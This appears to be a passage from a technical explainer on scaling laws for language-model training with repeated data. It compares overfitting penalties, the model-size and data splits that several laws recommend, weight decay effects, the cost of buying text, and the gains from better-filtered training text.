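The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. A longer version of the penalty, with four constants, is P·R^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ. To fit these equations, the researchers trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text, for up to 16 passes. They estimated the five original constants from 60 single-pass runs, then held them fixed and fitted only the penalty. On the runs with repeated text, the simple version explained 95.0 per cent of the variation in loss and the longer version explained 99.5 per cent. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, refitted to the same runs, explained 58 per cent.

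The table applies the four-constant version to a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens.

| Passes | Data term | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.406 | 0 | 1.406 |
| 4 | 0.778 | 0.033 | 0.810 |
| 8 | 0.578 | 0.135 | 0.713 |
| 12 | 0.486 | 0.288 | 0.774 |
| 16 | 0.430 | 0.484 | 0.914 |

Up to eight passes over the data, the benefit of more training outweighs the penalty for repetition, so the loss falls. Each further pass raises the loss, and at 16 passes it is higher than at four.

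Such a law favours larger models even though they overfit more, because the overfitting penalty grows as R^1.675 but only as N^1.345, and at a fixed budget a model twice as large makes half as many passes. Going from eight passes to four cuts R from 7 to 3, which reduces the penalty by 76 per cent. Doubling the model then multiplies what is left by 2.5, so the penalty ends up about 39 per cent lower. The data term is higher after fewer passes, so the smaller model can still be better at small budgets. The larger model gains the advantage as compute grows and the penalty comes to dominate.

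### Training the recommended models

Lovelace and colleagues tested each law's split directly, because neither a close fit nor an accurate loss forecast confirms it. For three combinations of text and compute, they trained the model that each law predicted would be best and measured its perplexity.

| Unique tokens and compute | DeepMind's law, counting repeats as new text | Law of Muennighoff and colleagues | Law of Lovelace and colleagues |
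|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5 × 10¹⁸ | 280 million parameters, 12 passes: 25.31 | 500 million, 7 passes: 23.91 | 700 million, 5 passes: 22.90 |
| 500 million, 10¹⁹ | 390 million, 8 passes: 18.95 | 550 million, 6 passes: 18.65 | 700 million, 5 passes: 18.48 |
| 500 million, 2 × 10¹⁹ | 700 million, 10 passes: 20.44 | 950 million, 7 passes: 19.34 | 2.2 billion, 3 passes: 17.73 |

The new law gave the best model each time, and the same models also had the best average score across 19 language tasks. In the first row, the perplexities of 25.31 and 22.90 differ by 0.10 in loss. In the second row, the two better models differ by only about 0.01 in loss. Even that gap is probably more than noise, because when Lovelace and colleagues retrained two of their own models, the perplexities changed by 0.01 and 0.04. The 2.2-billion-parameter model was about twice the size of any in the fit, so that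 row is a modest test of extrapolation.

The new law's splits did better than two alternatives in the test, but other splits might do better still. All the models were tiny by commercial standards, and nobody has run the same comparison with hundreds of billions of unique tokens.

The best split also depends on the training recipe. When Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0, the constant P in the simple penalty fell by about 70 per cent. The stronger setting made single-pass training worse, but it let models keep benefiting from compute. With 250 million unique tokens, they trained the best model under each setting at three budgets:

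| Compute | Perplexity, weight decay 0.1 | Perplexity, weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| 5 × 10¹⁸ | 22.91 | 21.66 |
| 10¹⁹ | 23.13 | 20.34 |

Under the usual setting, doubling the compute from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ made the model slightly worse. A different setting would have lowered the loss by another 0.13, but a developer who saw only the usual setting's results might conclude that no further improvement was possible with that text.

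### Three failures of the standard law

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, list three structural reasons why DeepMind's law breaks down when text is scarce.

The predicted loss has no upper limit. For a run on 10,000 tokens, the data term alone is about 72 in the re-estimated law, but a model that has learned nothing can get a loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4, by giving every token in a vocabulary of 32,000 the same probability.

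The law cannot represent overfitting. With the amount of text fixed, the predicted loss keeps falling as the model grows.

It also uses a single D for both the tokens the model processes and the unique tokens available. These counts are equal only when the model trains on every available token exactly once.

Bryant and Liu's replacement keeps them apart. With U for unique tokens and L₀ for the loss of a model that has learned nothing, it is

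L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/D^β + g·N^γ/U^δ

When h is small, the equation behaves like DeepMind's law with an extra term for overfitting, and when h is large, the loss levels off at L₀. In tests on held-out runs with more compute or more text than the runs used in the fit, the equation had the lowest error in 16 of 18 comparisons. On Muennighoff and colleagues' runs with the most compute, its typical error was 6 per cent, against 8 to 10 per cent for the other laws. The Delphi forecast had an error of 0.2 per cent, so loss remains much harder to predict when training data is repeated.

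The equation also changes how paying for text affects the best split between model size and training data. Bryant and Liu calculated the best plan for a total budget worth 10²² operations as the price of a token rises. The overfitting constants are illustrative, so only the direction of the results is informative.

| Price of a token, in operations | Parameters | Unique tokens | Passes | Share of budget spent on text |
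|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 billion | 320 billion | 1 | 0% |
| 10¹⁰ (web text) | 4.4 billion | 120 billion | 2.7 | 12% |
| 10¹² (licensed text) | 1.2 billion | 6.3 billion | 80 | 63% |
| 10¹³ (expert work) | 210 million | 860 million | 1,250 | 86% |

As text gets more expensive, the best model gets smaller if training can repeat the text, but larger if training is limited to a single pass. At the price of licensed text, with the re-estimated constants, the single-pass condition gives a model of about 40 billion parameters trained on 8 billion tokens, or one token for every five parameters. In a single pass, money saved on text can only go into a larger model. With repetition, it can go into more passes, and a small collection of text supports only a small model before overfitting sets in. A developer who buys text should therefore decide whether to repeat it before choosing a model size.

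### Better text

Each of these laws describes one mixture of text. If a developer filters the text or collects better text, the fitted constants change, and in principle so does the split between model size and training data.

Lovelace and colleagues repeated their runs on FineWeb-Edu, a heavily filtered educational part of the same web collection. The floor fell from 1.84 to 1.69, though this may only mean that filtered text is easier to predict. The coefficient A nearly tripled, but the other constants also changed, so the split between model size and data stayed almost the same. At 10¹⁹ operations, both sets of constants give a best model of a little over 400 million parameters, with 9.3 tokens per parameter for the ordinary text and 8.6 for the filtered text. The overfitting constant P differed by only 5 per cent between the two datasets.

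Better text can still matter far more than the split. Patel and Han measured a 12.0-fold efficiency gain for text and a 3.7-fold gain for model recipes. Spread evenly over six years, these come to about 51 per cent and 24 per cent a year. Under the re-estimated law, a model twice its best size needs about 19 per cent more compute to match the best split, much less than one year's gain from better text.

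The gains from the text and from the recipe were mostly independent. Patel and Han found that adding the two effects together explained 88 per cent of the variation in task scores. A developer could therefore choose better text without first redesigning the model. The result covers only public text and recipes.

The benefit of careful filtering may not hold for large models. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit most because they have little capacity to waste, while a large model may learn more from a bigger collection of lower average quality. Filtering also shrinks the supply of text. If only 5 per cent of a collection passes the filter, a run that would have read all of it once must read what remains 20 times, which is beyond the range where repeated text is nearly as useful as new text.

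They also caution against concluding that work on models was unimportant. Much of it kept training stable as models and computing clusters grew, which made larger runs possible, and a comparison of small runs cannot measure that benefit.
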